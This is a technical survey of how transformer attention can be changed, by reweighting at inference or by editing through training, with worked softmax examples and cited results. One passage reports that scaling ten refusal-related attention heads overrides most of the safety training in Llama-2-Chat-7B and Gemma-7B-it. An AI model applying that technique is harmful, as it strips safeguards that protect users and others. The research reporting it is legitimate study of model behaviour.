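# Changing What a Transformer Attends To: Reweighting at Inference Compared with Editing by Training

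## How attention works and where it can be changed

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large language models are transformers, and they generate text by predicting one token at a time. The transformer's distinguishing operation is attention, which computes how much information each position in the text takes from each earlier position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation.

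Developers commonly want to change attention in a trained model for two reasons. The model may give too little weight to part of its prompt, such as a safety instruction followed by a long user message, or it may reproduce something from its training data that they want removed. They can use two methods, both of which act on the same few attention equations. They can change the numbers these equations produce while the model runs, or train the model further so that the equations produce different numbers from then on.

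### From tokens to attention weights

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector at each position, so at any depth the vector is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token.

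Inside an attention layer, several heads work in parallel (the 2017 model had eight). Each head has its own matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn the residual stream at a position into a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that receives information, the keys and values to the positions that supply it. For receiving position $i$ and supplying token $j$, the head computes

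$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, $a_{ij}$ the attention weight and $d$ the number of entries in a query or key. The middle formula, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1, so each weight is a share. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training signals almost vanish. To stop a position from drawing on later tokens, they set those tokens' scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

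The output projection matrix $W_O$ then maps the head's result back to the residual stream. This step is usually described as concatenating the outputs of all heads and multiplying them by $W_O$ once, but Elhage and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to summing independent contributions from each head. They also pointed out that where a head attends is separable from what information it moves. Queries and keys determine the attention pattern, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine the information moved, so an intervention can change one without changing the other.

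A span is a run of tokens in the prompt, such as an instruction. Attention mass is the sum of the attention weights that a group of tokens receives.

### What happens when one score goes up

If a head's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. These add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding ln 3, about 1.10, to the last score raises its exponential from 1 to 3. The total rises to 13.107, and the weights become 0.564, 0.207 and 0.229.

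Multiplying the third weight by 3 and renormalising, with the scores unchanged, gives the same result. The weights become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.270, which sum to 1.180, and dividing each by 1.180 returns 0.564, 0.207 and 0.229. The agreement is exact because $e^{s+b} = e^{b} e^{s}$. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that multiplying a weight by $m$ and renormalising is identical to adding $\ln m$ to the score before the softmax. *COMPASS* (2025), a method against hallucination, relies on the same identity, and Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) use it in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* to write several published methods in one general form. Whether a method is "additive" or "multiplicative" is thus a matter of notation. The mask on later tokens can also be written either way, as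 a multiplier of zero or a bias of minus infinity.

The third token's share did not triple. It grew about two and a half times, and the other two tokens paid for the growth, each losing about 15 percent of what it had. In general, if a span holds attention mass $p$ and one multiplies its weights by $m$, its new mass is

$$p' = \frac{m\,p}{1 - p + m\,p},$$

and every other weight shrinks by the same divisor. A factor of 3 lifts a span from 1 percent of the mass to 2.9 percent, but from 60 percent to 82 percent. The same bias can be faint in one head and overwhelming in the next.

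A positive bias on a span can never reduce that span's attention mass, as *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) states in a formal proposition. But it can leave too little attention for the rest of the prompt. Guardieiro and colleagues derive this limit in a simplified model of rule-following. In their model, a stronger boost makes an instruction harder to override, but eventually the details needed to answer the question carry too little weight to have any effect.

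### Why a large weight need not mean a large effect

A head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results, so token $j$ contributes $a_{ij} v_j$ to the output. Suppose that in the example above, before any boost, the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the third token's has length 2. The first token gets 66.5 percent of the attention and contributes a vector of length 0.067, while the third gets 9 percent and contributes a vector of length 0.18, almost three times as long.

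Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the lengths of the weighted vectors in BERT, an early transformer language model, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads gave remarkably large weights to the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage. Those tokens contributed little, because their vectors tended to be shorter where their weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69).

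Direction matters as well as length, since vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore split a token's contribution into three factors:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j),$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value after the output projection and $o_i$ now stands for the layer's projected output. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the attention weight alone explained 45 percent of the variation in contribution among tokens after the first. Weight and direction together explained 83 percent. Cunningham and Cirone also deleted tokens to see which measure best predicted the damage to the model's predictions, and across four models raw attention weights did worst.

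For the first token in a text, the attention weight explained only 8 percent. This token is often called an attention sink. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and the spare weight tends to collect on the first token. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, cite a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 percent of heads. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They attribute this to the vector pointing slightly against the others and cancelling the noise from many small weights. That explanation is less certain than the measurement, but the measurement alone is reason to be careful about taking weight from the sink. In a head where the first token holds 80 percent of the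 weight, about four fifths of any weight added to a boosted span comes from the sink.

Moving attention to the right place does not guarantee a better answer. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the letter case of their prompts. Putting the words that held the answer in capitals increased attention to them in every non-reasoning language model tested, but accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others. The test does not isolate the effect of attention, because capitals can also change how the model splits words into tokens, and unfamiliar tokens may themselves reduce accuracy.

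### The places where one can intervene

The equations offer a short list of points at which to act.

| Place | Change | Effect on the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Add a bias $b$ before the softmax | Their weights shrink by a common factor |
| Weights | Multiply by $m$, then renormalise | The same, with $b = \ln m$ |
| Queries or keys | Alter the vectors before the dot product | Their weights readjust, by an amount that varies with the query |
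| Values | Multiply $v_j$ by $m$ | None within that head |
| Head outputs | Scale or shift $o_i$ | All tokens move together, since the head has already mixed them |
| Parameters | Change the matrices, or add trained ones | Any of the above, on every input |

Scaling a value is the edit most similar to changing a weight. Tripling the third value in the worked example is equivalent to using coefficients of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.270, which leaves the first two tokens' contributions unchanged. These coefficients are the boosted weights times 1.180, so within a single head the two edits produce output vectors that differ only in length. Their effects differ further when the layer adds its heads together, because the boosted weights in each head have their own divisor, which is 1.180 in this example.

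Zeng and colleagues prefer to edit values, partly for that reason and partly for speed. While generating, a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so one edit to a cached value lasts until the answer is finished, whereas a bias on the scores must be added again at every new token. They add that steering the weights prevents the software from using its fast attention routine, which never stores the full table of weights, and slows generation by up to 2.4 times. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* contradicts them, describing the additive form as compatible with FlashAttention, the best-known fast implementation. The disagreement seems to be more about software than mathematics. A fast routine that accepts a bias can add it while computing attention, but a method that must inspect or rewrite the finished weights cannot use such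 a routine. The same work gives a reason to avoid editing keys in some newer models. These models normalise queries and keys before the dot product, so editing a key disrupts the scale that the model learned, while adding a bias after the dot product does not.

Changing a head's output is less precise, because it can strengthen or weaken the head but can no longer single out a token. Even so, this may be a safer place to make strong edits. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) finds that edits just before the output projection can be stronger than edits after the feed-forward part before the text degrades, though the evidence comes from one small model on one software-testing benchmark.

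Current models follow the 2017 design only in part, which limits how their attention can be changed. Tan, Shen and colleagues catalogued 59 releases from 14 model families in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) and found a growing share of hybrids. In many models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so an edit to a cached value affects all of them. In sparse attention, each query uses only a selected subset of tokens, so a bias on a token outside that subset has no effect. Linear attention combines all past tokens into a fixed-size state, in which individual tokens have no weights. In Solar Open 2, 12 of the 48 layers use softmax attention and the other 36 use linear attention (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Those 36 layers have no token weights to change at inference, although training can still change their parameters.

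### Two routes and a neighbour

Inference-time reweighting changes attention during a run without changing the stored parameters. A person or an algorithm chooses a bias for each prompt, and removing the bias restores the original model. *COMPASS* goes further by updating the bias at every generated token. Edits to cached values also belong in this category, since they disappear with the cache.

Training-time attention editing means changing parameters, or adding trained ones, so that the model attends differently from then on. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, show what this does to the scores. They freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each of the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. If the adapters shift a query by $\Delta q_i$ and a key by $\Delta k_j$, the new score is $s_{ij} + \delta_{ij}$, with

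$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left( q_i \cdot \Delta k_j + \Delta q_i \cdot k_j + \Delta q_i \cdot \Delta k_j \right).$$

So a trained edit to queries and keys is also a bias on the scores. The adapter is fixed after training, but $\delta_{ij}$ depends on both tokens, so it varies from text to text. The design in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) is even closer to the worked example. Each head computes one extra number per token from the token's own vector and adds it to the scores. The model learns this computation along with its other parameters. The softmax turns the added number into a positive multiplier on the token's weight.

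The two methods differ in where the bias comes from. A bias applied at inference can use information from outside the model, such as the fact that tokens 5 to 20 are the operator's instruction. With a trained edit, that information has to come from the token vectors.

Activation steering, a third technique, adds a vector to the model's internal states during a run. It is easily confused with the other two because researchers call all three "steering". *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes the common version, which averages the states for prompts that show a wanted behaviour, subtracts the average for prompts that show an unwanted one, and adds a multiple of the difference $v$ to the residual stream: $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$. The idea dates from about 2023. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Turner and colleagues first took the difference between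 opposing prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues then averaged over many examples to get a steadier direction.

Activation steering does not set attention weights directly. It usually changes them anyway, in ways nobody chose, because later layers compute their queries and keys from the altered activations. A reweighted head can only change the mix of values from tokens already in the text, but a steering vector can add a direction that no token supplied, and training can do either.

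### What to ask of each route

The first test of an intervention is whether it achieves its purpose. Reweighting is usually meant to make the model follow an instruction or use a supplied fact. The purpose of training may be unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. The second test is how long the change lasts. Reweighting ends with the run, and anyone who holds the parameters can run the model without it. A trained change is stored in the parameters and copied with them, though a model that no longer produces a fact may still store it.

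The remaining questions concern side effects. The first is whether the model stays calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence still matches how often it is right. The second is whether it stays faithful, in two senses. Context faithfulness is answering from the supplied text when it conflicts with the model's memory, and explanation faithfulness is agreement between an account of why the model answered as it did and what caused the answer. The third is whether the change damages abilities it was not meant to affect. Jafari and colleagues regard the balance between steering a model and preserving its general usefulness as the basic difficulty of every steering problem, and the equations give reason to expect this difficulty with both methods. Reweighting always reduces the share of attention given to tokens outside the boosted span. Editing by training changes a matrix that acts on every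 prompt, including prompts unrelated to the edit.

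## Which changes can be written into the weights exactly

Some changes made at inference can instead be written into the stored weights without affecting the outputs. Much of an attention layer is matrix multiplication, and two matrices applied in sequence can be replaced by their product. If an engineer multiplies all of a head's queries by a fixed matrix at run time, they could instead multiply $W_Q$ by that matrix once, save the result and get the same outputs. Engineers call this folding. It suits input-independent interventions, which perform the same operation at every position of every prompt. An input-dependent intervention, such as boosting attention to one instruction, varies from prompt to prompt, and often no fixed set of parameters can reproduce it.

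### Temperature

A softmax temperature $\tau$ divides every score before the softmax. At $\tau = 2$, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the weights flatten from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. For a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$,

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{\tau} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\tau\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau}W_Q\, x_i\right)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

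so dividing the query projection by $\tau$ has the same effect, provided one also divides the query bias in models that have one. Dividing $W_K$ would work too, but where several query heads share one set of keys it would change the temperature of all of them. The flattened-attention teacher that Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, use for training is a case of this kind: one temperature in every layer and head, which one could save as an ordinary model file.

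A scale factor on a head can still be written into the weights exactly when a model uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), as many current models do. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Scaling a vector and rotating it can happen in either order, so the scale factor passes through RoPE unchanged, as Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. *YaRN* (2023), a method for extending the length of text a model can handle, stores its temperature in the rotation tables. It scales both queries and keys by $\sqrt{1/t}$, which divides their dot product by $t$. The tables are computed before the model runs, so the temperature adds no computation at run time and the attention code stays the same.

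Models that normalise their queries need a different fold. Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 do this, according to Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*. The usual normalisation replaces a query $q$ with

$$\hat q = g \odot \frac{q}{\sqrt{\lVert q\rVert^2/d + \epsilon}},$$

where $g$ is a learned gain, one number per entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Halving $W_Q$ halves both $q$ and its length, and the division cancels the change almost completely. To fold in a temperature one must divide $g$ by $\tau$ instead. If the heads of a layer share one gain, they must also share one temperature. Tao and colleagues measured how completely normalisation removes the influence of length by shuffling the lengths of keys among tokens in small models. The prediction loss rose by 0.188 in a standard model and by 0.00012 in a normalised one.

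All this assumes a constant temperature. *AdaRoPE* (2026) makes each head's temperature depend on context length and multiplies the query by the resulting number at run time. A single stored $W_Q$ cannot match this scaling at two lengths. The rule can still ship with the model, but as code with a few learned parameters.

### Scaling a head's output

A head adds its output, multiplied by its own block of the output projection, to the residual stream. Scaling that contribution by $s$ gives

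$$s\left(W_O^{(h)} o_i^{(h)}\right) = \left(s\,W_O^{(h)}\right) o_i^{(h)} ,$$

which is what the head would contribute if its block were $s$ times as large. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, built a control method on this operation and state the equivalence themselves. They call it scalar attention module intervention (SAMI). They represent a concept as a vector, for instance the average internal state over prompts that express it, and compare the vector's direction with what each head adds to the residual stream. The 3 to 10 heads that match best form the "module", and one number $s$ scales them all. This touches about 0.1 percent of the model's weights.

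The French module gave the clearest result. Google's Gemma-2-2B-it answered 85.35 percent of 3,188 French questions in French. Setting five heads to $s = -1$, so that they subtracted what they normally add, reduced this to 1.66 percent. Another method, which steers with a direction found by a separately trained network, reduced it to 3.98 percent at its best setting. Some other modules gave less clean results. Reversing a "San Francisco" module made the model list New York and London among the cities of California, and very large positive factors made it repeat the concept over and over.

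The gains in reasoning were small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 84.61 to 85.44 percent with $s = 1.4$, and Gemma-7B from 54.36 to 56.71 percent with $s = 1.2$. The Llama gain is weak evidence because it amounts to eleven of the 1,319 problems, and because Su, Kempe and Ullrich found the heads using 100 of the test questions, though not their answers, and chose $s$ by trying several values. Scores on commonsense and coding tests changed by −1.8 to +1.0 points, which suggests that these mild settings do little harm to other abilities. Su, Kempe and Ullrich claim only that the chosen heads' outputs point in the concept's direction, not that the heads cause the behaviour, so a module may include irrelevant heads or miss relevant ones.

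SAMI counts as an intervention at inference or as an edit to the weights depending only on where someone stores $s$, and the results would be the same either way.

### Adding a constant vector

Activation steering with a fixed vector folds just as easily. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the output of a linear layer as $Wh + b$, where $b$ is the bias. Adding $m$ times a vector $v$ gives

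$$Wh + b + m v = Wh + (b + m v),$$

so the steering vector becomes part of the bias. Llama models have no bias at most of these points, and there one has to add one. The equality also requires steering at every position. Many people steer only the tokens that the model generates, and a bias would act on the prompt as well.

The effect of adding a constant vector $c$ inside an attention head depends on whether it is added to the values, keys or queries. Adding $c$ to every value adds exactly $c$ to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1. Adding $c$ to every key after position encoding has no effect, because each score for a given query rises by the same amount, $q_i \cdot c/\sqrt d$, and the softmax cancels it. Adding $c$ to every query changes the attention weights, because $c \cdot k_j$ differs from token to token.

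Xu and colleagues extend the comparison to training. They write a trained edit as $(W + m\,\Delta W)h + b + m\,\Delta b$, with the same multiplier $m$, and vary $m$ for weight edits, adapters and steering vectors in two models. The curves had similar shapes. The model's preference for the target concept rose roughly in proportion to $m$ near zero and then flattened. Its ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer was best near $m = 0$ and declined in both directions, even when the change was stored in the parameters.

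Steering that depends on the model's current state is harder to write into the weights. A transformer block outputs $x + W_2F(x)$, where $x$ is the block's input, $F(x)$ is what the block computes from it, and $W_2$ is the block's last matrix. Applying a steering matrix $A$ to the output gives $(I + A)(x + W_2F(x))$, whereas retraining $W_2$ gives $x + (W_2 + \Delta W)F(x)$. Retraining leaves the $x$ term unchanged because no parameter sits on that path, while steering changes both terms. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore obtains an equivalence only to first order, for small changes. The approximation can be good in practice. The paper's trained steering came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full retraining, on average, with 0.04 percent of the parameters.

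### Changing every key

Suppose an edit multiplies each key by a fixed matrix $M = I + gP$, where $P$ projects onto certain directions and $g$ sets how much to strengthen them. Since $M(W_K x_j) = (M W_K)x_j$, the edit is equivalent to replacing the key projection $W_K$ with $M W_K$, as long as $M$ is applied before position encoding.

If $M$ acts after RoPE, the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ contains $R(i)^\top M R(j)$, where $R(i)$ is the rotation for position $i$. Ordinary rotary attention instead contains $R(j-i)$, which depends only on the distance between the tokens. This remains true for any new $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so a token's score with itself cannot depend on its position. New weights can therefore reproduce the edit exactly only if $R(i)^\top M R(i)$ is the same for every $i$, which requires $M$ to commute with the rotations, so that $M R(i) = R(i)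 M$.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that when all the pairs rotate at different speeds, an invertible matrix commutes with RoPE only if it rotates and scales each pair separately. So $P$ must keep or drop whole pairs, which a set of directions learned from data will almost never do.

Researchers who compress models ran into the same problem. According to *RAP* (2026), which shrinks the store of cached keys, earlier methods split the key projection into two smaller matrices, the second of which does not commute with RoPE, so the software has to rebuild the full keys at run time. *RAP* drops whole pairs instead, and so can fold the second matrix into the query projection. *FPTQuant* (2025) restricts its transforms to scaled rotations of the pairs for the same reason. Normalised keys add another problem, because moving a general matrix from after the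 normalisation to before it changes the length by which the normalisation divides.

### Equal outputs from different weights

These folds are exact in real arithmetic, but computers round the results. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) folds part of its key computation into another step and notes that the two versions may differ slightly because they multiply and add in a different order. Its remedy is to compare the scores from both versions on random inputs before training. Halving a matrix normally causes no rounding error, since it changes only the exponents of the stored numbers, but multiplying by 1.4 does.

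A fold is also not unique. Multiplying a head's $W_Q$ by $c$ and its $W_K$ by $1/c$ leaves every output the same, so a temperature can go in the queries, the keys, or both. The choice matters when someone modifies the model further. Kim rescaled heads this way in ELECTRA, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, and its predictions did not change. Kim then removed 22 heads from each version, guided by the size of their training gradients. Four of the heads removed differed between the versions. One pruned model reached 94.84 percent accuracy and the other 50.92 percent, close to guessing. Further training can also make the two versions behave differently, because their gradients differ.

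### Why a boost to a marked span does not fold

Suppose two users send the same three-token text, with attention scores 2, 1 and 0. One marks the second token for a threefold boost and the other marks the third. The first user's attention weights should be 0.447, 0.493 and 0.060, and the second user's should be 0.564, 0.207 and 0.229. A model with fixed parameters computes attention weights from the text alone, so no choice of parameters can give both users the right weights.

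The missing information has to enter through the input. Suppose that each token's vector contains a clean mark $m_j$, equal to 1 inside the span and 0 outside. Give the head one extra query entry that is always $\sqrt d$ and one extra key entry equal to $b\,m_j$. The score, still divided by $\sqrt d$, becomes

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j + \sqrt d\; b\,m_j}{\sqrt d} = s_{ij} + b\,m_j ,$$

which is exactly the boost, now produced by fixed parameters. The construction needs a spare entry that RoPE does not rotate and a mark that survives into every layer where the boost should act. Role embeddings, which add a vector to each token according to who wrote it, are one way to supply such a mark, but training has to teach the model how to use them.

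A visible mark in the text has less effect if the model hasn't been trained to respond to it. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, tested this with prompts that contradicted what the model had learned in training. Qwen3-4B scored 45.0 percent at following the unmarked prompt, 57.7 percent with double asterisks around the new fact, and 99.0 percent when the software deleted the asterisks and edited the keys of the tokens between them. But when the task was to name a person's occupation from a biography, Qwen3-14B scored about the same with asterisks alone (90.9 percent) as with the key edit (90.3 percent).

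Training can also teach a model to recognise an unmarked instruction from its wording or its place in the prompt. This imitates the boost only as far as those cues are reliable, and a user can copy the wording of an operator's instruction. Some input-dependent changes, such as boosting every occurrence of the word "not", avoid this problem because the tokens themselves identify where the change applies.

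### Scope, removal and access

A change folded into the weights applies to every request, whereas a factor applied at run time can differ between users, for example 1.4 for one and 1 (no change) for another. A trained adapter can work either way. The host can keep it in a separate file and load it only for chosen requests, or merge it into the main weights, where it applies to every request.

Whoever runs the model controls a run-time change. Li and colleagues, for example, insert their key edit through a hook, which is code that the software calls partway through a layer, and remove the hook after each generation. Customers who use a model only over the internet cannot switch off a hook or a folded edit unless the host offers a setting for it. Published weights include a folded edit but not a hook, so an auditor who checks only the weight file would miss the hook.

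Someone who knows the edit can still reverse a change stored in the file by dividing the head's block by $s$, subtracting the steering vector, or multiplying the new key projection by $I - \tfrac{g}{1+g}P$, which undoes $I + gP$. But when $s = 0$ or $g = -1$, the edit erases part of a matrix, and recovering it takes a copy of the original.

People who have a model's weights may not need to know how it was trained to override its safety training. Su, Kempe and Ullrich looked for the heads associated with refusing harmful requests in three models whose developers had trained them to refuse. Reversing ten heads raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0 to 71.1 percent in Llama-2-Chat-7B, and from 8.2 to 84.3 percent in Gemma-7B-it. The safety training was still in the released weights, but a single scaling factor applied to those heads overrode most of it.

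The two kinds of change also require different access to the model. Finding the heads for SAMI requires reading the model's internal states, and writing the result into the weights requires permission to change them, but afterwards the model runs on standard software at its normal speed. Boosting a marked span requires running code inside the attention layer every time, and the added time and memory depend on where that code acts. On long prompts, Li and colleagues measured 0.55 seconds per prompt for an unmodified Qwen3-8B. Editing keys added 0.03 seconds, while PASTA, an earlier method that rewrites the finished attention weights, added 1.03 seconds and, with ten prompts at a time, 23 gigabytes of memory. A customer who can send only text can't make either change and can only use visible marks such as asterisks.

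## Deciding which tokens matter

Raising some tokens' share of attention requires first choosing those tokens. A user can mark them by hand. Otherwise, an algorithm has to estimate token importance, which is how much a token matters to an output or to the output's certainty. Different algorithms measure different quantities, such as the attention a token receives or the change in a prediction when the token is missing, so they can rank the same tokens differently.

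### Marks made by the user

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, which takes "user-underlined segments" as input. Tokens in those segments score 1 and all others score 0. This scoring takes no computation, and any errors come from the person marking the text. Every token in a marked span also gets the same score, so "of" is boosted as much as the name next to it.

Chat software can mark the operator's instruction automatically because it has the instruction's start and end positions, but it has no record of which sentence in a long document answers the user's question. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) have the model itself find such sentences, because they consider human annotation too expensive in most cases.

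### Asking the model for the key sentence

Their method, AutoPASTA, runs the model twice. In the first run, the model receives the question and the passage and has to copy out the sentence that supports the answer. Because the model may misquote, a small embedding model $e$, which turns sentences into vectors, compares the generated sentence $g$ with every sentence $s_i$ of the passage and picks the closest:

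$$k = \arg\max_i \, \cos\big(e(g),\, e(s_i)\big).$$

In the second run, the model answers the question with $s_k$ highlighted. To highlight it, the software subtracts ln 100 from the scores of all tokens outside $s_k$ at selected heads, which divides their weights by 100 before renormalisation. For questions that combine two facts, AutoPASTA picks a sentence for each. One test question was about the length of the tidal estuary on which the town of Branford lies. Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, answered "Long Island Sound" without highlighting and "110 miles" with it.

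On HotpotQA, a set of such two-step questions, AutoPASTA raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's share of exactly correct answers from 42.58 to 58.08 percent. Adding the key sentences to the prompt as text did not help (42.10 percent), but highlighting the whole passage gave 54.88 percent. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from moving attention to the passage as a whole, and selecting the key sentences added the other 3.2 points.

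The typical error is choosing the wrong sentence, which the second run then makes hard to ignore. Zhang and colleagues made the choice harder by adding four retrieved passages to the one containing the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Vicuna-7B's gain shrank from 9.5 points to 4.3. But its score without highlighting also fell by more than half, so the smaller gain may be due as much to harder questions as to worse choices.

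AutoPASTA also takes extra time, since each question needs two runs. Gu, Yao and colleagues point out in *LLMSTEER* that a service which answers many questions about one document normally processes it once and caches the keys and values. On their hardware, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed 2.04 seconds to process 5,000 tokens, but 0.039 seconds for a new question when the cache was ready. AutoPASTA's second run cannot use that cache, because each question changes how the model processes the document.

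### Adding up the attention a token receives

The attention weights themselves offer a cheaper estimate. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026), in *DepthKV*, write the version used by H2O, a method that saves memory by discarding cached tokens, as

$$r_j = \sum_{i=j+1}^{N} a_{ij},$$

the total attention that token $j$ receives from all later tokens. No extra run is necessary, but the sum needs the full table of weights, which rules out fast attention routines. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, solve this by saving the input to one layer and recomputing the weights for that layer alone.

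Summing the attention each token receives from later positions favours early tokens. Suppose there are three tokens, and each position divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. The first token receives 1/2 from the second position and 1/3 from the third, for a total of 0.833. The second token receives 0.333 and the third receives nothing. Dividing each sum by the number of later positions narrows the gap between the first two tokens to 0.417 against 0.333, but does not close it, because earlier positions divide their attention among fewer tokens.

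Qin and colleagues avoid the sum for this reason when they select which tokens of a written answer to train on. They instead measure how much attention each answer token gives the prompt, averaged over heads, because every answer token can attend to the whole prompt. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With a 100-token prompt and the same evenly spread attention, the first answer token gives the prompt 99 percent of its attention and the hundredth gives it 50 percent. The prompt also usually contains the attention sink, so a head that attends mostly to the sink looks like one that attends to the instructions. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) handles the sink more bluntly by setting the first token's weight to zero before ranking the others.

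A less arbitrary correction multiplies attention by the length of the value vector. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer test $\lVert v_j \rVert \, r_j$. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared length, $\lVert v_j \rVert^2$, in a model that processes images. In the earlier example, the token with the small weight contributed almost three times as much as the token with the large weight, but the squared version scores it 54 times as high. Both versions lower the rank of a sink with a short value vector, though neither corrects for position or for the direction of the vectors.

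Gu and colleagues use attention received to choose tokens before any question arrives. In their method, LLMSteer, the model reads the document twice, after two differently worded instructions to answer from the passages. In each layer the software adds up the attention received over all heads and keeps the tokens that rank among the top $k$ both times:

$$T = \mathrm{TopK}\big(r^{(1)}\big) \cap \mathrm{TopK}\big(r^{(2)}\big).$$

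It then multiplies the weights of the tokens in $T$ by a constant. The printed formula does not renormalise the weights, so within a head the edit is equivalent to scaling those tokens' value vectors. Requiring agreement between two readings screens out tokens that ranked high because of one instruction's wording, but not the preference for early tokens or the sink, which affect both readings in the same way.

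LLMSteer does the two readings once per document, and every question can then use the same edited cache. On 100 test cases from each of three datasets, it answered up to 4.8 times faster than AutoPASTA. Its answers also scored about 7 percent higher on SQuAD and 11 percent higher on TriviaQA, two reading-comprehension sets. These results come from a single model and from Gu and colleagues' own reconstruction of AutoPASTA, whose code was not public. A version of LLMSteer that took the question into account improved less than the version that ignored it. This suggests that the benefit did not come from finding the sentence with the answer, and it fits the AutoPASTA result in which highlighting the whole passage produced most of the improvement. Gu and colleagues had not yet separated the effect of the boost from that of reading twice.

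Any choice of tokens made before the question is known can turn out wrong. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer warn that tokens which seem unimportant early on may become critical later. This risk is more serious for methods that delete tokens from the cache than for a boost, which keeps the other tokens but gives them a smaller share of attention.

### Gradients

A gradient scores every token at once. Let $f$ be the log-probability of the model's answer and $x_j$ the vector that represents token $j$ at the input. The quantity

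$$G_j = \left| \, x_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \right|$$

estimates how much $f$ would change if $x_j$ shrank to zero. It takes one forward and one backward pass however long the prompt is, though the backward pass needs more memory because the software has to keep results from every layer.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and removing a token is a large one. It also shrinks when the model gives the output token a probability $p$ close to 1. The derivative of that token's log-probability with respect to its logit, the raw score before the final softmax, is $1-p$. At $p = 0.99$ this factor is 0.01, so the input token responsible for the high probability may get a very small score.

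Gradients can also measure uncertainty. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* presents SemGrad, which takes gradients with respect to internal vectors that carry the meaning of the text, based on the assumption that a confident model's output distribution should be stable. SemGrad scores the uncertainty of a whole answer without sampling several answers, but it does not choose tokens to boost.

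### Shifting Attention to Relevance

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, developed the best-known estimator based on meaning. Their purpose was to predict when a model's answer is wrong. The usual starting point is predictive entropy, which for an answer $s = z_1 \dots z_N$ to a prompt $x$ they define as

$$PE = \sum_{i} -\log p(z_i \mid z_{<i}, x).$$

Every token counts equally in this sum, although a model can be uncertain about the word "of" without being uncertain about the fact. Duan and colleagues examined answers by OPT-13b, an older open model, to questions about short passages. Most tokens contributed little to the meaning, but together they accounted for most of the entropy. Because there are many more unimportant tokens than important ones, this does not show that the average unimportant token is more uncertain than the average important one.

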